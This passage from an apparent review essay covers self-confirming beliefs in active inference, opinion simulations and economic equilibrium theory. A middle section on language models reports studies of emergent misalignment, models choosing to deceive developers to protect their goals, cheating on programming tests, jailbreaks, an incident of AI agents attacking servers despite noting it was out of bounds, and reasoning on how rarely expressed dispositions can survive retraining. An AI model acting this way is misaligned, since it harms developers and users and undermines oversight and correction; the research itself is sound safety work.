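These predictions are testable, but so far only simulations support them. A stable shared state appeared in 18 to 23 per cent of the settings Beasley tried. Beasley offers this as a reason why the condition is rare, but the percentage of simulated settings does not measure how common the condition is among couples. The mathematics is also hard to reconcile with the interpretation. The main variable is the difference between the two people's beliefs, which is zero when they agree, yet Beasley counts a run as a shared delusion when a rescaled version of that variable ends up far from zero.

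### How much the assumption builds in

Albarracin and colleagues gave their agents a bias towards like-minded sources and then found groups of like-minded agents, so a critic could say that the result was built into the model. The settings make this hard to rule out. Correct and mistaken neighbours would be equally reliable at a bias of about 2.2, but the group experiments started at 3, so none of them included an unbiased group. Such a group would not have been a useful comparison anyway. Without the bias, a neighbour's post depends only on her belief and not on which claim is true, so an agent would learn nothing about the claims from reading it, and agents could not influence one another's opinions.

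The bias also affects how quickly agents commit to a view. Suppose an undecided agent reads a series of posts supporting the same claim, each from a neighbour whose opinion it does not know. About 9 posts would make it 99 per cent sure under the strongest bias, compared with about 33 under the weakest. Strongly biased groups may therefore split partly because their members make up their minds before news from the rest of the network reaches them, regardless of whose posts they prefer to read. To separate this effect from the effect of choosing sources, an experiment would have to vary the choice of sources and the persuasiveness of posts independently.

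The assumed bias did not determine the results alone. It led to consensus in some networks and division in others, and the effect of believed volatility contradicted the researchers' hypothesis. The simulations show that a preference for like-minded sources can produce division without any wish to be proved right. They don't settle whether people prefer such sources because they expect better information from them. *The nature of beliefs and believing* gives one reason why people might trust their own group more: changing deeply held beliefs is difficult, and belonging to a group gives people resources and helps them coordinate. This motive differs from curiosity but could lead to the same choices.

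### Models that block distant opinions

Older simulations of opinion often use bounded confidence, a rule under which people influence each other only if their opinions are close enough. If opinions run from 0 to 1 and the limit is a difference of 0.2, a person at 0.2 moves towards someone at 0.35 but is unaffected by someone at 0.6. *Emergence of metapopulations and echo chambers in mobile agents* (2016) uses a rule of this kind to represent confirmation bias among agents that move around and form groups. In that model, the bias reduced agreement within groups, so agents with different opinions ended up in the same group.

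Albarracin and colleagues object that bounded confidence prevents agents from taking in distant views and usually lets them see each other's opinions directly. Their own agents have to infer opinions from behaviour and can learn from anyone they read. This improves the psychological detail, but the modeller supplies the bias in both approaches. The approaches differ more clearly in their predictions for someone who has to listen to the other side. Under bounded confidence, a person beyond the limit has no influence, whereas in the active-inference model 14 posts from Ben could undo an agent's near-certainty if it read nothing else in the meantime.

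Existing data on real networks do not settle which account is better. Albarracin and colleagues did not fit their model to data. They cite *Echo Chambers on Social Media* (2020), a comparison of Facebook, Twitter, Reddit and Gab, as finding the most striking echo chambers on Facebook and Twitter, where information was most likely to reach users with similar leanings. Biased curiosity could produce this pattern, but so could several other processes. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of such models, describes work in which echo chambers emerged from individual biases alone, without technological filtering. According to the review, measuring echo chambers does not explain how they arise.

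Real users, unlike the simulated agents, can also change their networks. *Social Influence and Unfollowing Accelerate the Emergence of Echo Chambers* (2019) models agents who cut ties to those who disagree with them. Someone who has unfollowed Ben no longer sees his posts, even when she becomes curious about him. Researchers cannot test for biased curiosity in particular with posting data alone, because the data do not record what people expected to learn from each source before they chose one.

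### Sharing conclusions or sharing evidence

Groups can reinforce a mistake even when nobody prefers like-minded sources. *Federated inference and belief sharing* (Friston, Parr and colleagues, 2024) simulated three sentinels that sat back to back and watched someone walk around them. Each could see about a third of the horizon and continually told the others what it believed. Communication let the third sentinel work out where the person was by the third step, instead of remaining unsure until it saw him at the fifth. But the sentinels shared their finished beliefs, so each inherited the others' prior assumptions as well as their evidence. The researchers compare this to a "hive mind". They prevented each sentinel from hearing itself so that it would not count its own beliefs twice.

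That precaution does not stop a belief from coming back through someone else. Çatal, Van de Maele and colleagues (2024), in *Belief sharing*, showed this with simulated agents that searched for an object on a network of locations. In one simulation, two agents began with a slight belief that the object was at one of two places. The researchers restricted the agents' movements so that they could gather no more evidence about its location. They kept exchanging beliefs, and both became steadily more confident.

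Suppose two agents each give a location a probability of 0.6, and each treats the other's belief as independent evidence. Every exchange squares the odds, so the probability rises to 0.69, then 0.84, then 0.96, although neither agent has looked anywhere.

In another simulation, four agents began with a strong belief in the same wrong location. All of them eventually went there and didn't see the object, but they still could not rule the location out. Çatal and colleagues call this self-doubt, because the agents let their companions' beliefs override their own observations. Suppose all four agents put the probability that the object is there at 0.9. One of them looks and sees nothing, which, with the sensors in this study, is four times as likely if the object is elsewhere. On its own, the agent would lower its estimate to 0.69. If it then adds the beliefs of three companions who have made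 no relevant observations, its estimate rises to 0.999, which is higher than before it looked.

Agents can avoid these problems by sharing only what their latest observation implies about the object's location and leaving out what they believed beforehand. The others can then use that observation as if they had made it themselves. When Çatal and colleagues repeated both simulations with this rule, the false confidence and the self-doubt disappeared. In the example with four agents, one look that found nothing would lower everyone's estimate to 0.69, and a second would lower it to 0.36.

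Across all combinations of starting positions and object locations, however, pairs of agents that shared evidence found the object about as often as pairs that shared beliefs, and both did better than pairs that did not communicate. One likely reason is that the agents in the two troubled simulations began with a shared mistake, whereas agents in this task typically start with no favourite location. Sharing evidence protects against an error the group already has, so a test without such errors would not show this benefit.

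Çatal and colleagues acknowledge that the rule also requires honest agents that trust one another. Someone who doesn't trust a source at all will learn nothing from it, whether it passes on a conclusion or an observation. The simulated scientists in *Scientific Polarization* (2017) still polarised even though they shared unbiased evidence instead of just stating their beliefs. People may also be unable to follow the rule, because they often remember a conclusion long after forgetting what led them to it.

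The agents on the simulated Twitter also double-counted evidence. They treated each new post as fresh evidence about the claims, even when the neighbour who wrote it had learned nothing since her last post or had formed her opinion by reading theirs. As a result, whole groups became certain about a question that had no answer in their world. If they had shared only independent evidence, they would have had nothing to post and would have stayed undecided.

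## Language models and the persistence of trained values

A large language model, like the agents on the simulated Twitter, reads what others have written and adds its own text. In pretraining, the longest stage of its training, it learns to predict the next word or piece of a word in an enormous collection of text. Developers then use post-training to turn it into an assistant. Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, argue that such a model fits the theory of active inference except that it rarely observes the results of its own actions.

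### A predictor with a slow action loop

On this account, pretraining plays the role of perception. The language model adjusts its generative model of the input to reduce prediction error. But the input has no fixed point of view. Kulveit and colleagues compare training on it to overhearing conversations that switch every few minutes to different speakers in different years. A listener in that position would struggle to tell news from fiction, which may be one reason language models invent facts.

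A language model acts by producing text. Some of that text ends up on web pages, people carry out plans the model suggests, other software runs on its output, and readers pick up ideas from it. A few of these effects reach the text that developers use to train later models. In 2023, Kulveit and colleagues put the gap between model generations at about a year and noted that most effects never reached the training data. They foresaw three ways to tighten this feedback loop. Developers could train the next model on web text that includes the last one's output, fine-tune it on users' conversations, or update it continuously from each exchange. They predicted that a model in a tighter loop would learn to change the world to match its predictions.

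That prediction requires more than a closed loop. Next-word training fits a model to text that already exists, and it does not reward outputs for making later text easier to predict. A loop can still confirm a model's expectations without that reward. If a model fills thousands of web pages with the wrong date for a king's death, and nobody filters them out, a successor trained on them will learn to expect that date.

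*Active inference*, an April 2026 paper by Philip Wilson, Karl Friston and others, proposes using active inference to describe how much agency an AI system has. An observer who can read an active-inference agent's beliefs and preferences can explain each of its actions. The paper measures agency by empowerment, the most information that an agent's choice of action could carry about its next observation.

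The paper calculates empowerment for a T-maze like the simulated rat's, with cheese in one arm and a shock in the other. At the start the agent has 1 bit, because going left and going right offer the same gamble and only going to the cue has a different result. Once it has seen the cue, its three actions lead to three different results, which gives log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. Once it enters either arm, it is trapped and has zero empowerment. Wilson and colleagues conclude that people can control a system that has no agency only from outside, but have to influence the preferences of a highly agentic one.

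The maze gives this conclusion little support. The agent has the same preferences at all three values, so the measure describes the agent's situation more than its character. The paper also notes that a standard version of the maze, with 24 distinct observations, gives maximum empowerment from the start. Wilson and colleagues did not test a language model. Nobody can read a language model's preferences from a separate list of probabilities, so researchers have to infer them from its behaviour and find out what changes them, as experimenters did when they devalued the rat's food.

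### Text about AI that comes true of the model

Researchers can change the text about AI in a model's training data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most material about AI removed. For the other two, they supplemented ordinary text with invented news stories, research papers and fiction about AI systems, which behaved badly in one model's data and well in the other's. This added text made up about 1 per cent of the total.

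They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it 4,174 questions. Each question described a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned but tempting, such as deceiving the developers to protect the model's own goals. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers held back the other 1,503 to see whether any effect carried over to new situations. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before post-training.

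| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Most text about AI removed | 31 per cent | 22 per cent |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9 per cent | 6 per cent |

The good examples had a large effect that carried over to new situations, while the bad ones had a small effect that did not. Ordinary web text may already describe so many badly behaved machines that a few more examples make little difference. Tice and colleagues also point out that in many of the good examples an AI considers the bad action and rejects it. The model trained on almost no text about AI had no examples of such decisions in its training data.

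The term "self-fulfilling" fits language models unusually well. A model asked to write as an AI assistant writes what it predicts an AI assistant would write, so its prediction is also its behaviour. A man who predicts that he will drink too much can compare that prediction with his wish to drink moderately, but a model fresh from pretraining has no separate wish to compare its prediction with.

But the experiment covers only half of a self-confirming loop, because the researchers chose the documents and the models' answers never became training text. The models also chose between two written options rather than acting, and Tice and colleagues say that they measured only propensities. They had the resources for only one training run per condition, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance.

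The effect of the good examples survived post-training, which consisted of about two million example conversations followed by 270,000 comparisons between better and worse answers. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model with good examples chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model with ordinary text. The model with bad examples started worse than the ordinary one but ended up better. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour can make that behaviour easier for later training to target. When they added bad examples only towards the end of pretraining, some of the harm lasted.

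Timing mattered for the good examples too. Adding half a billion tokens of them in the last 1 per cent of pretraining changed the model more than spreading about ten times as many throughout. After post-training, the misalignment rates were close, at 15.2 and 13.2 per cent. If a language model learned by adding to counts, the order would make no difference and the smaller set would have had much less effect. The result looks more like learning with counts that fade, so that recent experience matters most.

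### When people and models learn from each other

People also change their beliefs after talking to language models, and later models learn from what those people write. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that this feedback loop could fix a whole population in false beliefs. People and models would each treat their own beliefs, repeated back to them, as independent evidence, as the searching agents did when they exchanged beliefs about an object's location.

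In their formal model, N agents repeatedly measure an unknown quantity with random error. Each combines its own measurements with the beliefs of others, weighted by precision and by trust. Suppose that one agent is a language model, which trusts each person to a degree λ₁, and that the others are people, who trust the language model to a degree λ₂ and never talk to one another. The group converges on the truth if

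(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ ≤ 1

If the product is greater than 1, the group is certain to miss it. With 100 people, this happens once trust in both directions exceeds 0.1.

A simpler case shows what missing the truth means here. Suppose a woman keeps measuring something, but also hears her own previous belief as if it came from someone else and gives it w times its proper weight. If w is greater than 1, her final estimate is a weighted average of her measurements in which the kth has the weight

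(1 − 1/w)(1/w)^(k−1)

If w is 1.1, the first ten measurements carry 61 per cent of the weight however long she continues, and her confidence grows without limit. When each measurement has a standard deviation of 1, her final estimate typically misses the truth by only about 0.22. Under the theorem, her belief would still count as false. The more serious problem is that she is certain of it and later evidence can no longer correct it, which would matter a great deal if her early measurements were misleading.

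Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows, so a large population does not automatically meet the condition for lock-in. Fact-checking and sources of knowledge that don't depend on users also work against lock-in.

Qiu and colleagues' simulation replaces numbers with opinions in ordinary language. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, played 100 people with views taken from a Reddit debating forum and an authority that had read everyone's views. Over 200 rounds, the simulated people consulted this authority and revised their opinions. On all four topics, opinions converged near 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The simulated people received no evidence from outside the group, so their agreement does not show that they would resist contrary facts. Qiu and colleagues want to add outside evidence in later work.

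It is also unclear how far these simulated people resemble real ones. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) found that people change their beliefs less than the language models that stand in for them. Results also depend on the language model. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026), simulated groups began evenly divided between strong agreement and strong disagreement. Groups played by Llama mostly drifted towards agreement, while those played by Gemma stayed divided for 100 rounds.

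The mechanism of lock-in may also differ between groups of language models and the formal model of Qiu and colleagues, in which lock-in comes from confidence that grows each time a belief returns. *One Axis, No Brake* (2026) studied groups of language models that answered factual questions together. Groups that started mostly wrong settled on a confident wrong answer, and hiding members' confidence from one another made no difference. The paper concludes that the models followed the majority.

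Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT models on one website over a year. They measured the diversity of the concepts in users' messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. Diversity fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend also turned downwards at each of the three dates when the site switched to a new version of a model. In a further analysis of the most active users, all six measures fell after updates, but only two of the falls were statistically significant, and the fall in the main measure was not (p = 0.07).

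Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why diversity dropped. A new version of a model differs from the old one in many ways, so a change in what people write about does not show that the new version had learned from its users. People's habits may also narrow their messages. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) found that chatbot users settle into a limited range of ways of asking. These habits could explain a gradual decline, but not a change in the trend on the date of an update.

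The formal model shows that such a loop could fix a belief in place, and the usage data are consistent with a weak effect. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that, even without lock-in, developers should treat people's preferences as something their systems help to form, and pay attention to how those preferences change.

### How quickly training changes a disposition

A language model may keep a value through one round of post-training and lose it in the next. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models (trained them further on a small set of examples) to write code with hidden security flaws. The models then also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this kind of broad bad behaviour after narrow training emergent misalignment.

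*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 per cent. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained to have a malicious character still did almost as well as before on a broad test of knowledge.

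Traces of the original disposition also remain. The activation-steering study took a pattern of internal activity associated with honesty from the original Llama model and added it to the misaligned one as it wrote. This lowered the misaligned rate from 40.7 to between 20 and 25 per cent without retraining. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), narrow training draws on a representation of character that the model already has. If so, a few examples can have broad effects because they only have to switch the model from one learned character to another.

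Training can seem to reverse the change just as quickly, but in one experiment most of the apparent rapid recovery depended on the length of the answers. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. About 40 safe examples removed most of the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. The model may have responded partly to the length of the answers rather than to the difference between good and bad advice.

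The usual test is also crude. Following earlier work, Rao and colleagues asked eight questions, collected 50 answers to each, and had another language model judge them. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that results from this method depend on the questions, the judge and the cut-off scores. They tested eight models on 13 sets of training data and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways, so a model may return to its old score without regaining its old disposition.

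Even training on harmless data can weaken a model's values. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), researchers gave some models their intended values from the start of pretraining, then trained all the finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples. Every model's scores on tests of values fell, though the models given values from the start still scored higher than the others. Those models had no clear advantage against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. The success rate of one kind of jailbreak rose from about 2 per cent to between 20 and 60 per cent across the models. It stayed at about 2 per cent when the researchers mixed 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry data, so the values in these models needed rehearsal, much as a habit does when its count fades.

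### Training a character to last

Some developers try to make good behaviour more durable by training a model to have a consistent character, often described in a document called a constitution. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested how well this works when later training rewards the opposite behaviour. They used invented documents, example answers and reinforcement learning to teach gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, a constitution that included rules against causing harm and against cheating on tests. They then used further reinforcement learning to reward harmful answers to requests rewritten as mathematics problems.

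The original model's rate of harmful answers to such requests rose from 8 to 82 per cent in 60 steps. The character-trained models reached 60 per cent in that time and had caught up by 120 steps. When the researchers kept rewarding adherence to the constitution on other requests, the rate was 65 per cent after 120 steps. A model whose character training left out the rule against harm learned about as slowly as the other character-trained models, so the delay did not come from that rule specifically. Giving reasons for the rules also made little difference, and reminding the models of their constitution afterwards did not restore their refusals.

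Some of the training did last. Lying on a test of honesty barely rose in the character-trained models compared with the original. In a separate experiment that rewarded cheating on programming tasks, the character-trained models learned to cheat but did so less than the original on short writing tasks. Character training seems to have limited the spread of cheating to other tasks, though it did not prevent the cheating that was rewarded. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that rewards of this kind may have contributed to incidents such as the attack by OpenAI agents on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds.

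Other results are mixed. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports that a model rewarded for beneficial traits was harder to corrupt, through prompts or fine-tuning, than a model given the same amount of other training. But Khursheed and colleagues cite studies in which ordinary skills training, or a small amount of conflicting data, erased good effects of late pretraining.

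The content of the values may also matter. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026), researchers trained a small model separately on each of 64 sets of six values, then tested whether it kept to them when someone else had written the beginning of its answer. Models trained on values that fitted together better tended to keep to them more reliably (rank correlation 0.43). This is close to a test for an attractor in behaviour, because it disturbs the model and checks whether it recovers, but the test covers only one answer and takes place after training has finished.

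*The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis* (2025) predicts that models will become harder to steer as they grow more competent and more aware of their situation. It proposes testing this by comparing models of different sizes, or one model at different stages of training. Experiments on a single finished model, such as gpt-oss-20b, cannot test this prediction.

### Training pressure and evidence

Fine-tuning changes a model even when the training examples contain no reason for it to change. The chemistry examples contained no argument that refusing harmful requests was wrong, and a reward for harmful answers is not evidence that harm is good. This kind of training is more like an experimenter resetting the simulated rat's preferences than like the rat finding that the food has moved. A value that such training removes might still survive any argument or observation that the model encounters in use.

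*Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that GPT-4.1's prior expectations outweighed what it observed when it played a poor person in a gambling task. The model saw the result of each round, but the risks it took had almost no relation to how many rounds it had played (a correlation of 0.032). Its beliefs about the odds could have changed without affecting its choices, so researchers would have to ask about them separately. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) calls alignment "selectively sticky" because later training can easily damage a model's safety behaviour, while some of its decisions are hard to change even with legitimate instructions. In some conditions, fine-tuning made those decisions harder to change.

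The harmful answers from the character-trained models often involved what looks like explaining away. In 92 per cent of them, the written reasoning contained an argument that the rules did not apply, for example because a home-made knife was "just a small weapon". This was true of only 34 per cent of the original model's harmful answers. In Gershman's terms, an auxiliary assumption about what the rule covers was revised instead of the rule itself. A person who distrusts a test protects a belief that continues to guide her behaviour. Here the reasoning still upheld the rule but the behaviour changed, and the written reasoning may not have caused the answer.

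Whether a trained value can prevent further training from changing it depends on who supplies the training examples. When developers write the answers that a model has to imitate, the model cannot avoid them, just as a patient in exposure treatment cannot avoid what they fear. In reinforcement learning, the model produces the answers and the algorithm strengthens those that score well, so it cannot strengthen an answer that the model never gives.

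Suppose, with invented numbers, that a training algorithm takes eight answers to each harmful request, rewards only those that comply, and changes the model only when the eight scores differ. A model that complies 8 per cent of the time produces at least one harmful answer for about 49 per cent of requests. A model that complies once in a thousand times does so for less than 1 per cent, so it has far fewer chances to learn the behaviour. A model that never complied would not change at all. For the same reason, a harmful disposition would be more likely to survive training that rewarded only good answers if the model rarely gave any.

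This could partly explain why the character-trained models learned more slowly, since they gave fewer harmful answers to begin with. Khursheed and colleagues did not test that explanation. Researchers could test it by training two copies of a model with the same rewards, one on its own answers and the other on both its own answers and harmful ones written by someone else. If the trained value lasted much longer in the first copy, the model's own choices would be protecting it. If the value weakened equally fast in both, how long it lasted would depend on how firmly the earlier training had set it.

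## When a self-confirming belief is stable and when it breaks

An agent uses its belief to choose a policy, then forms its next belief from the data that policy produces. If one round of this loop turns a belief b into T(b), a self-confirming belief is a fixed point, where T(b) = b. It is stable if small departures from it shrink from one round to the next, which they do when the slope of T at that point lies between −1 and 1.

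### A student with three possible scores

Take an invented student who practises on long sets of problems. She solves nine in ten of the problems she works on seriously and one in ten of those she rushes. Her confidence b is the share of problems she expects to solve, and it determines the share she takes seriously, b²/(b² + (1 − b)²). Her score is therefore

p(b) = 0.1 + 0.8b²/(b² + (1 − b)²)

After each set, she adopts her score as her new confidence. Her confidence and score are equal at about 0.11, 0.5 and 0.89. At 0.5 the slope of p is 1.6, so a small departure grows by 60 per cent each round. If she starts at 0.55, she scores 0.58, then 0.62, then 0.69, and after seven rounds she is at 0.88. If she starts at 0.45, she falls to 0.11 just as quickly. At 0.11 and 0.89 the slope is 0.25, so a small departure shrinks by three-quarters each round.

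Both outer beliefs are accurate while she holds them, so her ordinary scores can't show her which one to hold. She mistakenly treats the score as a fact about her ability, when it depends on how many problems she takes seriously. At the low point, she takes only about one in 63 seriously.

The loop has two stable points only because she acts so decisively on her confidence. The exponent 2 in the formula works like γ, the precision with which an active-inference agent applies expected free energy to its choices. With an exponent of 1, she would take 11 per cent of problems seriously when her confidence was 0.11. The only fixed point would then be 0.5, which would be stable. The two outer points appear once the exponent exceeds 1.25. Lowering it to 1.25 or below would make her choices less decisive and free her from the low point, but it would also remove the high one.

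A change in her circumstances can also end her low confidence. Suppose a tutor's help adds five points to every score. Her confidence rises from 0.11 to 0.19, stops there, and falls back when the tutor leaves. Help worth more than about 7.6 points removes the low fixed point. With ten points of help, her confidence passes 0.5 in the tenth round. If the tutor leaves after nine rounds, it falls back to 0.11, but if he leaves after ten, it keeps rising to 0.89.

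If she learned from counts, the fixed points would be the same, but luck would matter less as the counts grew. With a total count of 10 at the low point, eight successes in a row would take her past 0.5, but she would need 78 if the total were 100.

### Other shapes of the loop

Avoidance produces a different kind of stability. The simulated bacterium that never runs gets no data about running, so if something changed its estimate slightly, the estimate would stay at its new value. The slope is 1 across a range of beliefs, and every belief in that range is a fixed point, but none attracts the others. The bacterium's policy is still stable, because any estimate low enough to rule out running leads it to keep tumbling.

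When two agents repeatedly treat each other's beliefs as independent evidence, they count the same evidence more than once. Exact indecision is a fixed point, but an unstable one, because double counting amplifies even the slightest leaning and moves both agents towards certainty.

A belief can also be an attractor when the agent's actions play no part in confirming it. Spisak and Friston (2025), in *Self-orthogonalizing attractor neural networks emerging from the free energy principle*, derive networks of simple units in which each unit's state depends on its own bias and on the states of the units connected to it. Activity in such a network tends to converge on certain patterns, which encode its prior beliefs. Sensory input adds to the biases, and the network settles on a compromise between the input and one of these patterns. This could make an interpretation stable even in an agent that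 never acted, but it cannot explain the student's two stable scores, because those depend on what she does.

### Equilibrium without the truth

Economists studied self-confirming beliefs long before active inference existed. In a Nash equilibrium, their usual starting point, each player's strategy is the best reply to what the others actually do. Fudenberg and Levine (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, require only that it be the best reply to what she believes about the others, and that her beliefs be correct about situations that arise in play. She may be wrong about what would happen if she acted differently, and however often the game is repeated, no player sees anything that contradicts her own beliefs. The woman who takes the back stairs to avoid her neighbour is in this position.

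Knowledge from outside the game can rule out some of these equilibria. *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 1999) develops a stricter version in which players also use what they know about one another's payoffs. If the woman knew that her neighbour was lonely, she could work out that he would probably welcome a visit, without ever having visited him.

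The definition fits an active-inference agent that considers only instrumental value, if we treat the logarithm of its prior preference as its payoff. Valuing information as well can remove self-confirming equilibria but cannot create new ones. Suppose an agent that values information has settled on one action and has nothing left to learn from it. Every other action must then score worse even with its information gain included, and worse still without it. A purely instrumental agent with the same beliefs would therefore make the same choice. The reverse doesn't hold, because an agent that values information may try another action to learn from it when an instrumental agent would keep repeating the first.

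The definition also covers some cases of explaining away. For example, the woman who decides that a test is worthless, and that a worthless test always gives good results, predicts every later result correctly. The definition does not cover groups that count the same evidence repeatedly, because their members misjudge the evidence they receive.

### When the model leaves out the truth

In a self-confirming equilibrium, the agent's model is accurate about everything the agent observes. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) drops this requirement. It separates the true environment from the agent's subjective model, much as active inference separates the generative process from the generative model. The subjective model is a set of possibilities that need not include the true environment.

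In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, the agent's strategy is the best one given her belief, and her belief includes only the possibilities θ that minimise

K(σ, θ) = Σ σ(x) E[ln Q(y|x) − ln Q_θ(y|x)]

Here σ(x) is how often she takes action x, y is the consequence, Q is its true distribution and Q_θ is the distribution according to θ. The expression is a KL divergence averaged over her actions. An action she never takes has no weight in the average, so no evidence constrains her beliefs about it.

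One of their examples is a seller who can charge 2 or 10. On average she sells 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one, so the low price earns 68 and the high price 20. She believes that demand falls along a straight line, but the lines she considers possible are all less steep than the true one. If she always charges 2, the line that best fits her sales predicts that she would sell 10 units at the high price and earn 100, so she tries it. If she always charges 10, every line that fits predicts that she would sell at least 26.8 units at the low price and earn at least 53.6, so she goes back. In the only equilibrium, she charges 10 once in every 36 periods and believes that both prices earn about 67. She keeps trying both prices, but more trials would not correct her beliefs about either.

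Another example is an instructor who praises or criticises students after a performance. Neither has any effect, and each performance is independent of the last. But poor performances tend to be followed by better ones and good performances by worse ones, because extreme results are rare. The instructor's model does not account for this, so she concludes that criticism helps and praise harms. She also loses reputation when she criticises good work or praises bad work. If that loss is twice the performance's distance from the average, she criticises about 81 per cent of performances, as calculated from their formula.

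If someone made her praise and criticise at random, she would see no difference in what followed each and would lose her belief. But once she could choose again, she would mostly criticise the weaker performances, and the misleading evidence would return. She would lose the belief for good only if her model allowed that one performance might not predict the next. Esponda and Pouzo note that an instructor with such a model would learn that her comments have no effect.

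Esponda and Pouzo prove that every problem of this kind has at least one equilibrium, and that if behaviour settles down, it settles at an equilibrium. They do not prove that it always settles. In a partial converse, they show that behaviour can converge to a given equilibrium if agents' choices include small mistakes that vanish over time.

These results assume exact Bayesian updating, finite sets of actions and outcomes, and a situation that repeats unchanged. The results on learning also assume that agents maximise their immediate expected payoff and that what each action is worth to them varies slightly at random. Esponda and Pouzo extend the result on settled behaviour to agents who plan ahead, provided that all the best-fitting possibilities predict the same outcomes for the actions the agent takes.

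The theorems therefore cover an instrumental active-inference agent that repeatedly chooses between the same two actions, if it updates its beliefs exactly and its preferences vary slightly at random. They do not strictly cover the bacterium, because the direction it faces depends on its last move. They also do not cover agents that choose actions to gain information, because information gain depends on the agent's current belief and cannot be written as a fixed payoff for each outcome.

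A Berk-Nash equilibrium may also be unstable. If the student benefits more from taking a problem seriously the more confident she is, all three of her fixed points can be Berk-Nash equilibria, including 0.5, which she would leave after the slightest disturbance.

### Competition from a better model

So far, the agent has had only one model. Ba (2021), in *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts*, gives her a rival to compare it with. She acts on her current model and updates her beliefs within it, but also tracks how probable each model makes everything she has observed. The ratio of the two probabilities is called a Bayes factor. She switches to the rival when the ratio in its favour exceeds a fixed threshold greater than 1, and can later switch back.

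Ba calls a model globally robust if an agent who starts with a suitable belief within it has some chance of keeping it forever against any rival model, including the true one. Ba proves that this holds exactly when the model has a self-confirming equilibrium that an agent using only that model might enter and never leave. An agent can therefore keep a false model even when the true one is available, but only if the false model comes to predict perfectly the outcomes of the actions the agent settles on.

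One of Ba's applications concerns investors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that shares rise in 60 per cent of months and that an investor learns about the market only by investing. An optimist who thinks they rise in 80 per cent of months keeps investing, and on average the monthly results slightly favour the true model. If he switches to that model when the Bayes factor in its favour reaches 20, he does so after about 29 months on average. An extreme pessimist keeps his money in cash. His model and the true one make the same predictions about cash, so the Bayes factor stays at 1 however long he waits.

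The student resembles the optimist more than the pessimist. Suppose she records how seriously she took each problem and compares her model with one in which success depends on effort. Even at the low point, she occasionally takes a problem seriously, and when she does she usually solves it, which is unlikely under her model. With a threshold of 20, she would switch to the alternative after about 110 problems, so her belief is stable only while the alternative doesn't occur to her.

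The pessimist's belief lasts only if she holds it firmly at the start. Ba shows that if the agent begins with a sufficiently open mind about the possibilities within her model, some rival can always displace it. Some self-confirming equilibria are also unstable. In one of Ba's examples, the belief that supports the equilibrium makes two actions look equally good, while two other hypotheses fit the data equally badly. Random variation in the data keeps changing which of these hypotheses looks better, and whenever the one that favours the non-equilibrium action is ahead, the agent takes that action.

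Considering more rival models does not always help an agent adopt or keep the true one. If the number of rivals is unlimited, some will fit chance patterns in the data better than the true model does, and even an agent who starts with the true model may abandon it. Ba recovers the original results by limiting the number of rivals and requiring a high enough threshold for switching.

Ba also finds that overconfidence is more likely to persist than underconfidence. An overconfident worker who produces less than he expected may blame a colleague's ability and adjust his own effort accordingly. In Ba's model, this belief about the colleague then reinforces itself, whereas an underconfident worker's belief counteracts itself. This could explain why overconfidence is common without assuming that people enjoy thinking well of themselves.

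Ba's switching rule resembles how active inference compares models. The logarithm of a Bayes factor is the difference in log model evidence, and when beliefs are exact, this is the difference in free energy with the sign reversed. But Ba's agent maximises payoffs over time and never chooses an action to find out which model is better. An active-inference agent that sought this information would fall outside the theorem, and might give up a self-confirming belief that the pessimist keeps.

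Models can also be selected by their payoffs instead of their fit. *Which misspecifications persist* (2023) studies populations in which a few people adopt a wider model than everyone else, and the models that lead to higher payoffs spread. A more accurate model may therefore not spread. Among small changes that improve the fit, the ones that spread are those whose new best actions actually yield higher payoffs. The student at 0.11 would do worse than students who took their work seriously, even though her forecasts are as accurate as theirs.

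An agent might guard against this by suspecting that all its models are wrong. *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) studies an agent who hedges against that possibility but worries less when a model has explained past observations well. The pessimistic investor's model explains his cash returns perfectly, so his worry would fade even though he has never tested his beliefs about shares.

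### Equilibria between active-inference agents

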